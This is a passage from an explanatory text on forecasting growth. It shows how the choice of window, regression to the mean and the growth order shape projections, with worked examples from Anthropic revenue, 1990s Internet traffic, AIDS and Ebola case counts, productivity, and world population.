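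In practice nobody knows the date or size of the change for certain. Pesaran and Timmermann suggested trying several windows on recent data and keeping the one that forecasts best, or averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths. A simpler version is to plot rolling growth rates for a short and a long window together. If the rates agree, the long window is safer. If they have diverged, the growth rate has probably changed, and the plot shows roughly when. Window length also affects how wide the range around a forecast should be.

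A longer window doesn't help when the early data are poor. Nielsen (2023), in *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene*, calculated growth rates for carbon dioxide emissions from cement production since 1900. The rates fluctuate widely until about 1950, possibly because the early figures are inaccurate, and much less afterwards. Nielsen fitted one trend to the whole series, which projects a peak in 2075, and another to the data since 1950, which projects a peak in 2045. Nielsen trusts the shorter window more.

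### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue growth at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is an extreme case of a growth rate that depends on the window. Revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Caijing, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue exceeded the $16.3 billion for the entire first half of 2026 (Kitson, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, 2026). But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

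| Window | Growth | Doubling time | One-year multiple | Quarterly revenue a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 144% | 2.3 months | 35 | $600 billion |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 5.4 months | 4.7 | $79 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1,127% | 3.3 months | 12 | $208 billion |

Google's revenue for the same quarter was about $128 billion, according to Caijing. Depending on the window used to measure growth, a doubling-time projection puts Anthropic's revenue a year later either well below Google's present revenue or at almost five times that amount.

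The one-year window is the least noisy of the three and avoids seasonal effects, but it averages over a rise and a fall in the growth rate. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.8 billion, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026). Calculated from that figure, growth averaged 86% a quarter over the two quarters up to then, and was 144% in the next quarter and 47% in the one after. The yearly average of 87% a quarter is close to the first of these rates but not to the later two.

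Even 47% may overstate current growth, because a comparison of quarterly totals includes some growth that happened during the earlier quarter. Suppose revenue rose by the same percentage every month from January to June. Growth of 144% between the first two quarters then requires about 35% a month, which would put June 31% above the second quarter's monthly average. If revenue had then stayed at its June level through September, the third quarter would still have come out 31% above the second. To reach 47%, revenue needed to grow by only about 6% a month from July on, which is a doubling time of 12 months, compared with the 5.4 months implied by 47% a quarter.

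Blodget reached a similar conclusion from preliminary figures, estimating that revenue barely grew between July and September. Both calculations are rough because neither uses published monthly figures. One slower quarter could be a pause or the start of a lasting slowdown, and four quarters of data are too few to tell which. A forecaster who has to pick a number should at least show the results for all three windows.

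### Internet traffic in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, many people in business and government believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three to four months. In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* reported that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold each year, and credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. The Associated Press carried the estimate as a government finding. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved there could not be enough optical fiber to meet demand. UUNET's owner, WorldCom, was still making the claim that year, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

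Part of the confusion came from switching between definitions. In *off-topic*, a discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the Commerce Department's figure to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But Odlyzko found that from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole Internet.

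The claim had once been true of traffic. The National Science Foundation ran the main American backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well. The private companies that took over published little, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate, comparing several methods for December 1997. The telephone company MCI reported 170 terabytes a week and carried 20 to 30% of all traffic, which implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month. Traffic at the public exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, implied about 4,000. The methods rely on some of the same guesses, but their results are close enough to rule out a figure ten times higher.

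| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6 a year over two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7–2.7 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2 |

In 1995 and 1996, internet traffic grew roughly a hundredfold, doubling about every 110 days. Millions of people were connecting for the first time, and new web browsers filled pages with pictures. In each of the other years, traffic roughly doubled. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out in 1998 that the Inktomi paper used no data from after 1996, so the Commerce Department was presenting the growth rate from a brief spurt as the current rate.

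Averaging over a longer window would have helped, but not enough. From December 1990 to December 1997, traffic grew about 3.1-fold a year, a doubling time of seven months. A 100-day doubling time would have taken traffic from 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to about 6 million by the end of 2000. The seven-year average would have taken it to about 93,000, and one doubling a year to 24,000. The actual figure was between 20,000 and 35,000, so the projection from the seven-year average was still three to five times too high, because that average included the spurt.

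The rolling yearly growth rates were more useful. Traffic roughly doubled each year for four years, grew nearly tenfold a year for two, and doubled again in 1997. One year of slower growth could have been a dip, but it matched the years before 1995, so the spurt was much more likely to be the exception. A five-year window ending in 1999 would have been worse than a one-year window because it would still have included the whole spurt. In 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko expected from the longer record that traffic would keep doubling every year. The estimates up to 2000 agree, but they are also Coffman and Odlyzko's own.

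Other evidence available at the time included a table in the Commerce Department's own report, on the same page as the UUNET claim. It shows the number of computers connected to the Internet rising from 1.8 million in July 1993 to 19.5 million in July 1997, or 1.8-fold a year. Simple arithmetic would also have raised doubts. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Traffic would then have averaged 1.5 million bits per second around the clock for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems that could send at most 28,000.

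Experienced engineers at large networks did not believe the claim, but they rarely said so in public. Odlyzko collected their recollections in 2010 and summarized them in an off-topic thread on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when they asked their managers for money. Newcomers at small companies tended to believe it because their own traffic was growing very fast. One recalled a business whose traffic grew a thousandfold in two years, but the growth of a small network that is winning customers is weak evidence of how fast total traffic is growing.

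Investors and network builders lost money because of the mistake. Dreazen's *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, reports that the 100-day claim led more than a dozen companies to build networks. Odlyzko estimated that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere, figures that TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats from *The Economist*. The claim cannot explain all of that spending, because the stock market was also rising quickly for other reasons.

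### How well one decade's growth predicts the next

Even a carefully measured growth rate may not last. National economies are a good test because statisticians have measured the growth of many of them over several decades. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compares each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in the next, using data from the 1950s to the 2000s for up to 142 countries.

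The correlations between countries' growth rates in neighboring decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Growth in one decade therefore explained only about 6 to 13% of the differences between countries in the next. With two decades in between, the correlations were 0.15 and −0.02. Longer windows did not fix this, as the correlations between neighboring 20-year periods were still only 0.26 to 0.46. When Pritchett and Summers used 10, 15 and 20 years of past growth to predict the next decade, the longer windows predicted better in the 1980s and worse in more recent years.

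The slope of the relationship is more useful to a forecaster than the correlation. It was about 0.3, so a country that grew 5 points faster than average in one decade grew, on average, only 1.5 points faster in the next. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Extrapolating a growth rate amounts to assuming a slope of 1. A better first guess is

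expected growth = average + 0.3 × (past growth − average).

China's income per person grew 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, and the long-run world average is about 2%. The formula gives 4.3% for the following decade. Pritchett and Summers also accounted for China's income level, since poorer countries had recently been growing faster, and got 5.0% for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after that. The projected size of China's economy, which was $8.9 trillion in 2013, depends heavily on the growth rate chosen.

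| Assumption for growth per person | China's GDP in 2033 |
|---|---|
| 9.7% a year continues | $60 trillion |
| 7% a year | $36 trillion |
| 5.0%, then 3.3% (regression to the mean) | $21 trillion |
| 2% a year (the world average) | $14 trillion |

Fast growth was somewhat more persistent than slow growth. The slope was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and only 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Even a slope of 0.44 predicts growth of about 5% for China. Extrapolation works for countries that are already growing at close to the average rate. Denmark's income per person grew 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916, and extending that rate for 100 years from 1910 overestimates 2010 income per person by only about 11%. Pritchett and Summers applied 94 years of growth to the 1910 figure and came within about 1%. They attribute the close match to Denmark's near-average growth, since extrapolation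 and regression give nearly the same answer near the mean.

Forecasters expected some slowing in growth, but less than was typical historically. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014), a response to Pritchett and Summers's paper, objects that forecasters do not really extrapolate. It cites a semi-official report that expected China's growth to slow to 7% later in the 2010s and to 5 or 6% by 2030. Pritchett and Summers had already argued that even 7% for two decades would be about two standard deviations above their prediction. They also found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014 to 2018 had a slope of 0.48 against past growth, compared with 0.26 in the historical record for similar periods.

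China's official growth figures for 2014 to 2023 average about 6% a year, or a little over 5.5% per person. That is above the 5.0% Pritchett and Summers predicted, but much closer to it than to 9.7%. The decade also included a pandemic. One country cannot confirm a statistical pattern, and some economists doubt the official figures.

The value of 0.3 applies to national incomes over a decade and should not be used for company sales or Internet traffic. To use the same method there, a forecaster would need growth rates from many comparable companies or networks, including those that failed. Even without this data, a forecaster can reasonably expect an exceptionally high growth rate to fall, and one who expects it to last should explain why.

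## Working out which kind of growth a series shows

A forecaster can try to identify the kind of growth in a series by plotting the data in several ways and seeing which plot is straight or flat. An exponential series is straight on a logarithmic scale, while a hyperbolic series such as 1/D is straight when its reciprocal is plotted against time. This method gives clear answers when the data span several doublings and have small errors. But many of the series that people want to project span only one or two doublings, and then several forms fit about equally well.

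### Six tests

In the table, p is the growth order, the exponent in dS/dt = rS^p, and K is the ceiling of a logistic curve.

| Test | Sub-exponential (p below 1) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln S against time | bends down | straight | bends up | nearly straight, then flattens |
| 1/S against time | falls more and more slowly | falls more and more slowly | straight line down to zero | levels off at 1/K |
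| Growth rate against time | falls, in the end like 1/t | flat | rises faster and faster | falls to zero |
| Growth rate against size | falls along a curve | flat | straight line up from the origin | straight line down to zero at K |
| Each doubling time divided by the one before | constant, above 1 | 1 | 0.5 | rises, then no more doublings |
| Slope of log(dS/dt) against log S | p | 1 | 2 | starts near 1, is 0 at half of K, then negative |

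The reciprocal plot is the quickest check for hyperbolic growth. In *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, Nielsen applies it to the world's population and finds that 1/S stays close to the line 8.724 − 0.004267t, where t is the calendar year and S is the population in billions. The line gives 0.22 billion people in the year 1000, 0.96 billion in 1800 and 2.5 billion in 1950, and it reaches zero in 2044. In 2022, when the population reached 8 billion, the line implied 10.4 billion. This gap is easy to miss on the graph because the reciprocal falls from 4.5 to 0.4 between 1000 and 1950, which leaves all later years in the bottom tenth of the axis. A plot of the growth rate is much better for recent years, and it makes the turn in the early 1960s obvious.

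Growth rates are worth plotting against both time and size, because how a rate falls can greatly affect the quantity's final size. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematics of Predicting Growth*, gives formulas for projecting size from each plot. Suppose a growth rate fell from 3% to 2% a year over the past 20 years, while the quantity grew 1.65-fold. If the rate keeps falling linearly with time, the quantity peaks in another 40 years at 2.5 times its size at the start of the 20 years. If the rate keeps falling linearly with size, as on a logistic curve, the quantity levels off at 2.9 times its starting size. On a Gompertz curve, where the rate falls by the same proportion every year, it levels off at 4.4 times. The three curves differ by less than 1% over the past 20 years.

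Besides using a longer window, Nielsen handles noisy growth rates by fitting a smooth polynomial curve to the data and taking the slope from that. Fluctuations in the growth rate have little effect on the size of the population. For Sweden, Nielsen found that a constant rate reproduces the population reasonably well until near the end of the record, although the real rate did not fluctuate around a constant value. Nielsen concludes that only the general trend of the rate matters. A good match to population size is therefore weak evidence for the growth rate behind it.

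The last two tests in the table give a number instead of a shape. The slope of log(dS/dt) against log S estimates the growth order, but a running total and its rate of increase can have different orders. If total cases grow with the cube of time, their order is 2/3, while new cases per year grow with the square of time and have order 1/2.

### Fitting the growth order

The generalized-growth model of Viboud and colleagues is the growth-order equation for cumulative cases, with p limited to values between 0 and 1. They fit it to the early rise of an outbreak, about three to five generations of the disease, where a generation is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. They set the starting size to the first observation, then choose the r and p that minimize the sum of squared differences between the model's new cases and the reported counts. To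 estimate the uncertainty in p, they generate 200 artificial outbreaks from the best curve, with random variation in each count, and refit the model to each one. The middle 95% of the resulting p values is the uncertainty range. Finally, they test whether the model improves on the fit of a plain exponential enough to justify the extra parameter.

| Outbreak | Data points | p | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
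| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 9 weeks | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 9 weeks | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 |
| AIDS, New York City, 1982–2002 | 11 years | 0.57 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 9 weeks | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan, 1985–2012 | 11 years | 0.50 | 0.47–0.54 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 11 days | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 |
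| Ebola, Uganda, 2000 | 6 weeks | 0.68 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Ebola, Congo, 1976 | 20 days | 0.40 | 0.22–0.60 |
| Ebola, Margibi (Liberia), 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.96 | 0.80–1.0 |
| Ebola, Guéckédou (Guinea), 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.71 | 0.31–1.0 |
| Ebola, Montserrado (Liberia), 2014 | 10 weeks | 0.60 | 0.46–0.77 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

The average across all 20 outbreaks was 0.61. Viboud and colleagues conclude that sub-exponential growth is common, especially for diseases that do not spread through the air. Two exceptions are measles, which is airborne but came out at 0.51, and smallpox, which spreads mostly by close contact but came out at 0.95. Where a range reaches 1, the data do not rule out exponential growth. The ranges are probably too narrow, because the simulated outbreaks include only chance variation, while real reports also arrive late and in batches.

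A small error in p can change a projection a great deal. With five starting cases and r at 1.5 per day, the model gives about 1,450 cases after 60 days if p is 0.46, and about 12,500 if p is 0.62. Both values of p lie inside the range for Montserrado, the county that contains Liberia's capital.

### AIDS in the United States

Most early models of AIDS assumed that cases would grow exponentially, as in other epidemics. Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, looked at the national count of cases that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) kept. They plotted the cube root of the total against time from mid-1982 to early 1987, and the points formed an almost straight line. Their best fit was

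A = 174.6(t − 1981.2)³ + 340,

where A is the cumulative number of cases and t is the date in years. The curve matches the data to within 2% while cases rise from about 700 to 39,000, which is more than five doublings.

The first five doublings on this curve take 6.6, 7.1, 8.4, 10.3 and 12.8 months. The fifth is 1.24 times as long as the fourth, close to the 1.26 expected for pure cubic growth. The slope of log(dA/dt) against log A between mid-1983 and mid-1986 is 0.70, close to the 2/3 expected for cubic growth. An exponential projection from the growth rate at the start of 1984, with a doubling time of about eight and a half months, would have given 102,000 cases by spring 1987, 2.6 times the number on the curve.

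Colgate and colleagues rejected newspapers' claim that education about safer behavior had lengthened the doubling times, because people usually develop AIDS years after infection. Those who fell ill in the early and mid-1980s had caught the virus in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before warnings could have changed many people's behavior. The epidemic was also not running out of people to infect, since even the first few thousand cases followed the cubic curve. A variable delay between infection and illness could turn exponential growth into cubic growth for a short time at the start, at most.

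They proposed that people mix mostly with others whose behavior is about as risky as their own, so the virus spreads first through the small groups at highest risk, then more slowly through larger groups at lower risk. To get cubic growth, they had to assume that the number of people at each level of risk falls with the cube of that level. They supported this with thin evidence from surveys at London clinics and American data on sexual behavior published in 1948. The cubic form is much better established than the explanation. They could not check whether cubic growth continued after early 1987, because the CDC widened its definition of AIDS that year and the typical reporting delay grew from three months to about two years.

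### Ebola in West Africa

The CDC's Ebola projection is a well-known example of repeated doubling extrapolated far ahead. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) fitted a spreadsheet model to data up to the end of August 2014. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The model projected that, if nothing changed, the two countries would have about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015, six doublings later. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that true cases were 2.5 times reported cases, which raised the January figure to 1.4 million.

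The model had done well for dates within about two weeks of the latest data. It projected 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September, against 2,407 reported, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone for 13 September, against 1,620 reported. By 27 December, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola* (2015), Liberia had 8,012 reported cases instead of the projected 226,000, and Sierra Leone had 9,409, more than the projected 7,600. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had a final count of just over 28,600 cases and 11,310 deaths, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2016). The fairest projection to compare with that case count is the 550,000, since both numbers count reported cases.

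Meltzer and colleagues stated that the January figure assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behavior, and that the higher projections would become very unlikely as help arrived. They also suggested that three months might be a better limit for such projections, although their own ran for almost five. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the difference to new treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behavior, which would mean that the projection was sound but its assumptions did not hold.

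The district data suggest that the condition was only part of the problem. Chowell and colleagues took weekly counts for districts with at least 100 cases and plotted the logarithm and the square root of each outbreak's running total. Over three or more generations of the disease, about six weeks, the logarithmic plots bent, and linear or quadratic growth fitted better than exponential growth. The curve for Guéckédou, where the epidemic began, had already bent before the authorities notified the World Health Organization in March 2014, so control measures could not have caused the bend.

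A rough calculation shows how much of the error could come from the form of growth. Liberia had 2,407 cases on 9 September. With a doubling time of 17.5 days, the middle of the CDC's range, exponential growth from there gives about 180,000 cases by 27 December. Growth of order p = 0.6, the estimate for Montserrado, gives 30,000, and p = 1/2 gives 24,000. The form of growth could therefore account for most of the error, but 24,000 is still three times the reported 8,012. The rest must have another cause, because weekly cases in Liberia fell from about 600 in mid-September to between 100 and 150 in late December, and new cases cannot fall when p is between 0 and 1.

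However, a forecaster in September 2014 could not have just used p = 1/2 for Liberia, because new outbreaks kept adding to the total and the national curve looked exponential at the time. If each district's cases grow with the square of time and new districts join at a steady pace, the national total grows with the cube of time, which is hard to tell from an exponential over a few doublings. The district evidence is also mixed, since the range for Guéckédou includes p = 1 and Margibi's outbreak was close to exponential. Nobody can be sure how many cases there would have been without help, but the district curves make 1.4 million unlikely. The same tests are worth running on the parts of a total whenever data for them exist.

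### Does productivity grow by a constant amount?

Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially. They measure it by total factor productivity (TFP). *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, from The Roots of Progress, describes TFP as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labor more productive. Economists don't observe TFP directly but calculate it as the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labor do not explain.

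Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. The growth rate was therefore 2.45% at first and about half that 40 years later, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the slowdown in American productivity growth is the falling percentage rate that linear growth produces.

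Philippon fitted a line and an exponential to total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the early years equally well, but the line predicted the later years much better. The line rises from 1 in 1947 to 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential through the same 1947 and 1983 values stays within about 5% of the line between those years but reaches 3.54 in 2019.

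Philippon repeated the test with ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the estimated trend each year. The exponential forecasts had larger errors than the additive ones in every country, by 30 to 60% on average, depending on the period and settings. With a constant population, the exponential model projects that the American economy will be 2.0 times as large in 2060 as in 2020 (range 1.6 to 2.6), while the additive model projects 1.59 times (range 1.42 to 1.76). Output in the additive model still grows faster than linearly, because higher productivity leads to more investment in capital, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

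One objection to Philippon's case for additive growth concerns noise. The additive model assumes random swings of constant absolute size, while the exponential model assumes swings in proportion to TFP. Yearly percentage swings in American TFP fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while the absolute swings stayed about the same size, which Philippon counts in favor of additive growth. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critique that the additive model does better on recent data mostly because its assumption about noise is better, and that exponential models do better over longer periods.

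Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more formal test. Each year, each model gives a probability distribution for TFP ten years later, and the test scores the model by how much probability it gave to what happened. They began with 90% confidence in the exponential model. Their confidence in the additive model stayed near 10% until the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%. The additive model's central forecasts also had a lower average squared error, a measure that does not depend on the assumed noise. This largely answers the objection about recent data.

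This evidence does not settle whether growth is additive over longer periods. Philippon finds that the yearly increment jumped in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and in the United States around 1930. A line that may become steeper at unknown dates can fit almost any rising curve. The additive model therefore looks like the better guide for the next few decades, provided there is no jump, but it is much less informative about the next few centuries. The evidence from fast-growing countries is also mixed. Taiwan's TFP is close to a straight line, but the result for China is ambiguous. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, Jones and colleagues describe American TFP growth as "conditionally additive".

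### How many doublings the tests need

Jones and colleagues also estimate how long it takes to tell a line from an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at size 1 and a forecaster knows its initial growth rate g exactly. The exponential e^(gt) and the line 1 + gt then differ by about (gt)²/2. If each measurement has an error of σ, the gap becomes n errors wide after

t = √(2nσ)/g.

With growth of 2% a year, errors of 1% and n = 2, this takes ten years. Faster growth shortens the wait in proportion.

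That is a best case. In practice a forecaster estimates the growth rate from the same data, and a fitted exponential can tilt to hide much of the curvature. Suppose instead that someone has ten evenly spaced measurements with independent errors, and asks whether their logarithms bend. After N doublings, the middle of the curve lies about 0.06 × |1 − p| × N² from a straight line between its ends, in natural logarithms. For the bend to be twice as large as its own uncertainty, the data must span about

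N = 5.4 × √(σ/|1 − p|)

doublings, where σ is the error as a fraction.

| Error of each measurement | Linear (p = 0) or hyperbolic (p = 2) | p = 1/2 or 3/2 | p = 0.9 or 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 doublings | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The AIDS data covered more than five doublings with errors of about 2%, far more than the test needs to tell cubic growth from exponential growth. American TFP did not double between 1947 and 1983, which helps explain why the line and the exponential fitted it equally well. Real series usually need more data than the table suggests, because a recession or a wave of infection pushes several measurements in the same direction. In ordinary data, three doublings is a reasonable minimum for telling clearly different forms apart, and five for detecting slight departures from exponential growth. The same problem affects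 recent data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

A break in a series can make it take longer to identify the kind of growth. Jones and colleagues ran their test on the data that Robert Solow used in 1957 to measure American productivity from 1909 to 1949. Faster growth after 1930 made an additive series look somewhat exponential, so the test did not show which of the two models fit better. They conclude that Solow's choice of the exponential model was reasonable given the evidence available then.

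### When several forms fit

Nielsen usually advises choosing the simplest form when several fit equally well, unless the growth rate rules it out. This works well for describing past growth, but a form's simplicity is not evidence about future growth. Suppose a quantity grew from 1 to 4 in 20 years and someone measured it ten times with errors of 10%. Those two doublings are too few to rule out any of the three forms below.

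| Years from the start | Sub-exponential (p = 1/2) | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 40 | 9 | 16 | infinite |

The forecaster should project the series with all three forms and report the results together. Five years ahead, the highest projection is 1.4 times the lowest, which may be close enough for many decisions. Ten years ahead it is 2.6 times the lowest, and 20 years ahead the data barely constrain the projection. Dropping a form because its projection looks strange is risky, although the hyperbolic curve must stop fitting before it reaches infinity.

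Evidence from outside the series can sometimes narrow the choice between forms of growth. A disease that spreads only between neighbors should not grow exponentially for long, and a product that most households already own must be close to a ceiling. Forecasters can also weight the forms by how well each has predicted so far. The usual formula can put nearly all the weight on one form even when the data are noisy, so Jones and colleagues make the weights respond only a quarter as strongly to differences in forecasting record. This keeps a few lucky years for one form from eliminating another that may still turn out to be right.

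## Turning a trend in the growth rate into a projection

Once a forecaster has a series of growth rates and some idea of their form, two steps remain. The forecaster draws the simplest line that follows the rates, then extends it and adds up the growth rates along the extension. Since the growth rate is the slope of ln S, the rates over any period add up to the rise in ln S. If f(t) stands for the line, then

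S(t) = S0·exp(∫ f(t) dt),

where S0 is the size at the start of the projection. *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* solves this equation for several simple lines. Three of them cover most series whose growth is slowing.

### Three lines and the curves they give

Suppose first that the growth rate follows a straight line in time, a + bt. Then ln S rises by at + bt²/2, and

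S = C·exp(at + bt²/2),

where the constant C makes the curve pass through a known size. If b is negative, growth stops when a + bt = 0, at t = −a/b, and the quantity shrinks after that. The arithmetic is easier if time starts at the beginning of the projection. With a starting rate r0 that falls by c each year, the peak comes after r0/c years, at a size of

S0·exp(r0²/(2c)).

If the growth rate instead follows a straight line in size, a + bS with b negative, the quickest route is through the reciprocal, Z = 1/S. Substituting it into the growth equation gives dZ/dt = −aZ − b, so Z moves exponentially towards −b/a. Turning Z back into S gives

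S = 1/(Ce^(−at) − b/a),

which is the logistic curve. Its ceiling is a/|b|, the size at which the line reaches a growth rate of zero, so a forecaster can read it straight off a graph of growth rate against size. Nielsen warns against calling this number a carrying capacity, meaning the population an environment can support. It is only the limit of the fitted curve, unless a and b come from measured ecological limits.

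In the third case the growth rate falls by the same proportion every year, as r0·e^(−kt). Adding up these rates gives

S = S0·exp[(r0/k)(1 − e^(−kt))],

a Gompertz curve. It climbs towards a ceiling of S0·exp(r0/k) and never quite gets there.

The table applies all three lines to a quantity that starts at size 1, growing at 2% a year. In each case the growth rate initially falls by 0.04 percentage points a year, so the first curve peaks after 50 years.

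| Years ahead | Rate linear in time | Rate linear in size | Rate falling by a fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.37 |
| Long run | falls towards 0 | 2.00 | 2.72 |

Whether the growth rate is fitted against time or against size hardly affects a 20-year projection, but it is the most important choice in a 100-year one. Japan's growth rate fell roughly in a straight line from 1975 to about 2007, whether Nielsen plotted it against time or against size. The line fitted against time gives a GDP that peaks at $5.5 trillion in 2006 (in 2010 dollars) and then declines, while the line fitted against size gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of $6.6 trillion. The two curves are almost identical until shortly before the peak. Actual GDP then kept rising and stayed close to the logistic curve. Nielsen points out that no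 government will accept a shrinking economy if it can avoid one, which would have been a reason to prefer the logistic curve in advance.

A falling growth rate can level off above zero. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, Nielsen finds that the growth rate of the world's GDP was levelling off at about 2.5% a year. Extending that trend gives nearly exponential growth and a world economy about 12 times as large in 2100 as in 2000.

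### Why fit the growth rate instead of the size

It may seem simpler to fit a curve to the sizes themselves and extend it. A polynomial with enough terms will pass close to almost any past data, but it extrapolates badly. Take a sixth-order polynomial that passes exactly through seven evenly spaced values. Its prediction for the eighth is

1, −7, 21, −35, 35, −21 and 7

times the seven values, added together. An error of one unit in the fourth value therefore moves the prediction by 35 units. A straight line fitted to the same seven values gives none of them a weight above 4/7, so the same error moves its prediction by 0.57 units at most. With more data points than terms the polynomial behaves better, but the problem remains, and it gets worse with every further step ahead.

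The same objection applies to a polynomial fitted to growth rates. Nielsen fitted a sixth-order polynomial and a straight line to the growth rate of British GDP per person from 1830 to 2008. The polynomial followed every gentle swing in the growth rate and reproduced GDP per person almost perfectly, but outside the years of the data it rose or fell steeply, depending on where the data ended. The straight line missed the swings but still reproduced the general course of GDP per person, and it was virtually the same whether fitted to raw or smoothed growth rates. Nielsen accepts polynomials for smoothing past data but rules them out for forecasting.

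Fitting the rate also helps because a projection starts from the slope at the latest date, and an error in that slope is easy to see on a graph of growth rates.

Extrapolating a straight line avoids wild projections, but it misses any later change in the trend. Nielsen's line for Britain rises from growth of 1.0% a year in 1830 to 2.0% in 2008, and extending it gives about 2.1% today. British growth per person since 2008 has been far slower than that.

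### World population since 1963

Nielsen's main example uses yearly population figures from the US Census Bureau, which were good enough to need no smoothing. The growth rate has been falling since about 1963, and Nielsen saw two ways to describe the fall. A rate that falls by a fixed proportion each year fits the whole stretch from 1963 to 2016. A straight line fits only from about 2000, though Nielsen thought the rate might have settled onto it. The straight line is

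r = 0.2520 − 0.0001197t,

where t is the calendar year. In 2017 it gives 0.0106, or 1.06% a year. It falls by 0.012 points a year, so it reaches zero in 2105. The Bureau's figure for 2017 was about 7.4 billion people. For 2050, 33 years later, the calculation is

ln(S/7.4) = 0.01057 × 33 − 0.0001197 × 33²/2 = 0.284,

which makes S 1.33 times 7.4, or 9.8 billion. The same sum for 2105 gives the peak of 11.8 billion.

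In the other description, the growth rate is almost the same in 2017, at 1.05%, and halves every 49 years. This also gives 9.8 billion people in 2050, then 12.4 billion in 2100 and a ceiling of 15.6 billion. Nielsen considered this description more reliable because it is based on more data.

Both of Nielsen's lines are far better than a projection that holds the growth rate constant from 1968. The world had about 3.5 billion people that year and was growing at a little over 2% a year. Constant growth of 2% would give 11 billion people in 2026 and 48 billion in 2100. The actual figure for 2026 is 8.3 billion, according to *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute INED compiles from United Nations data.

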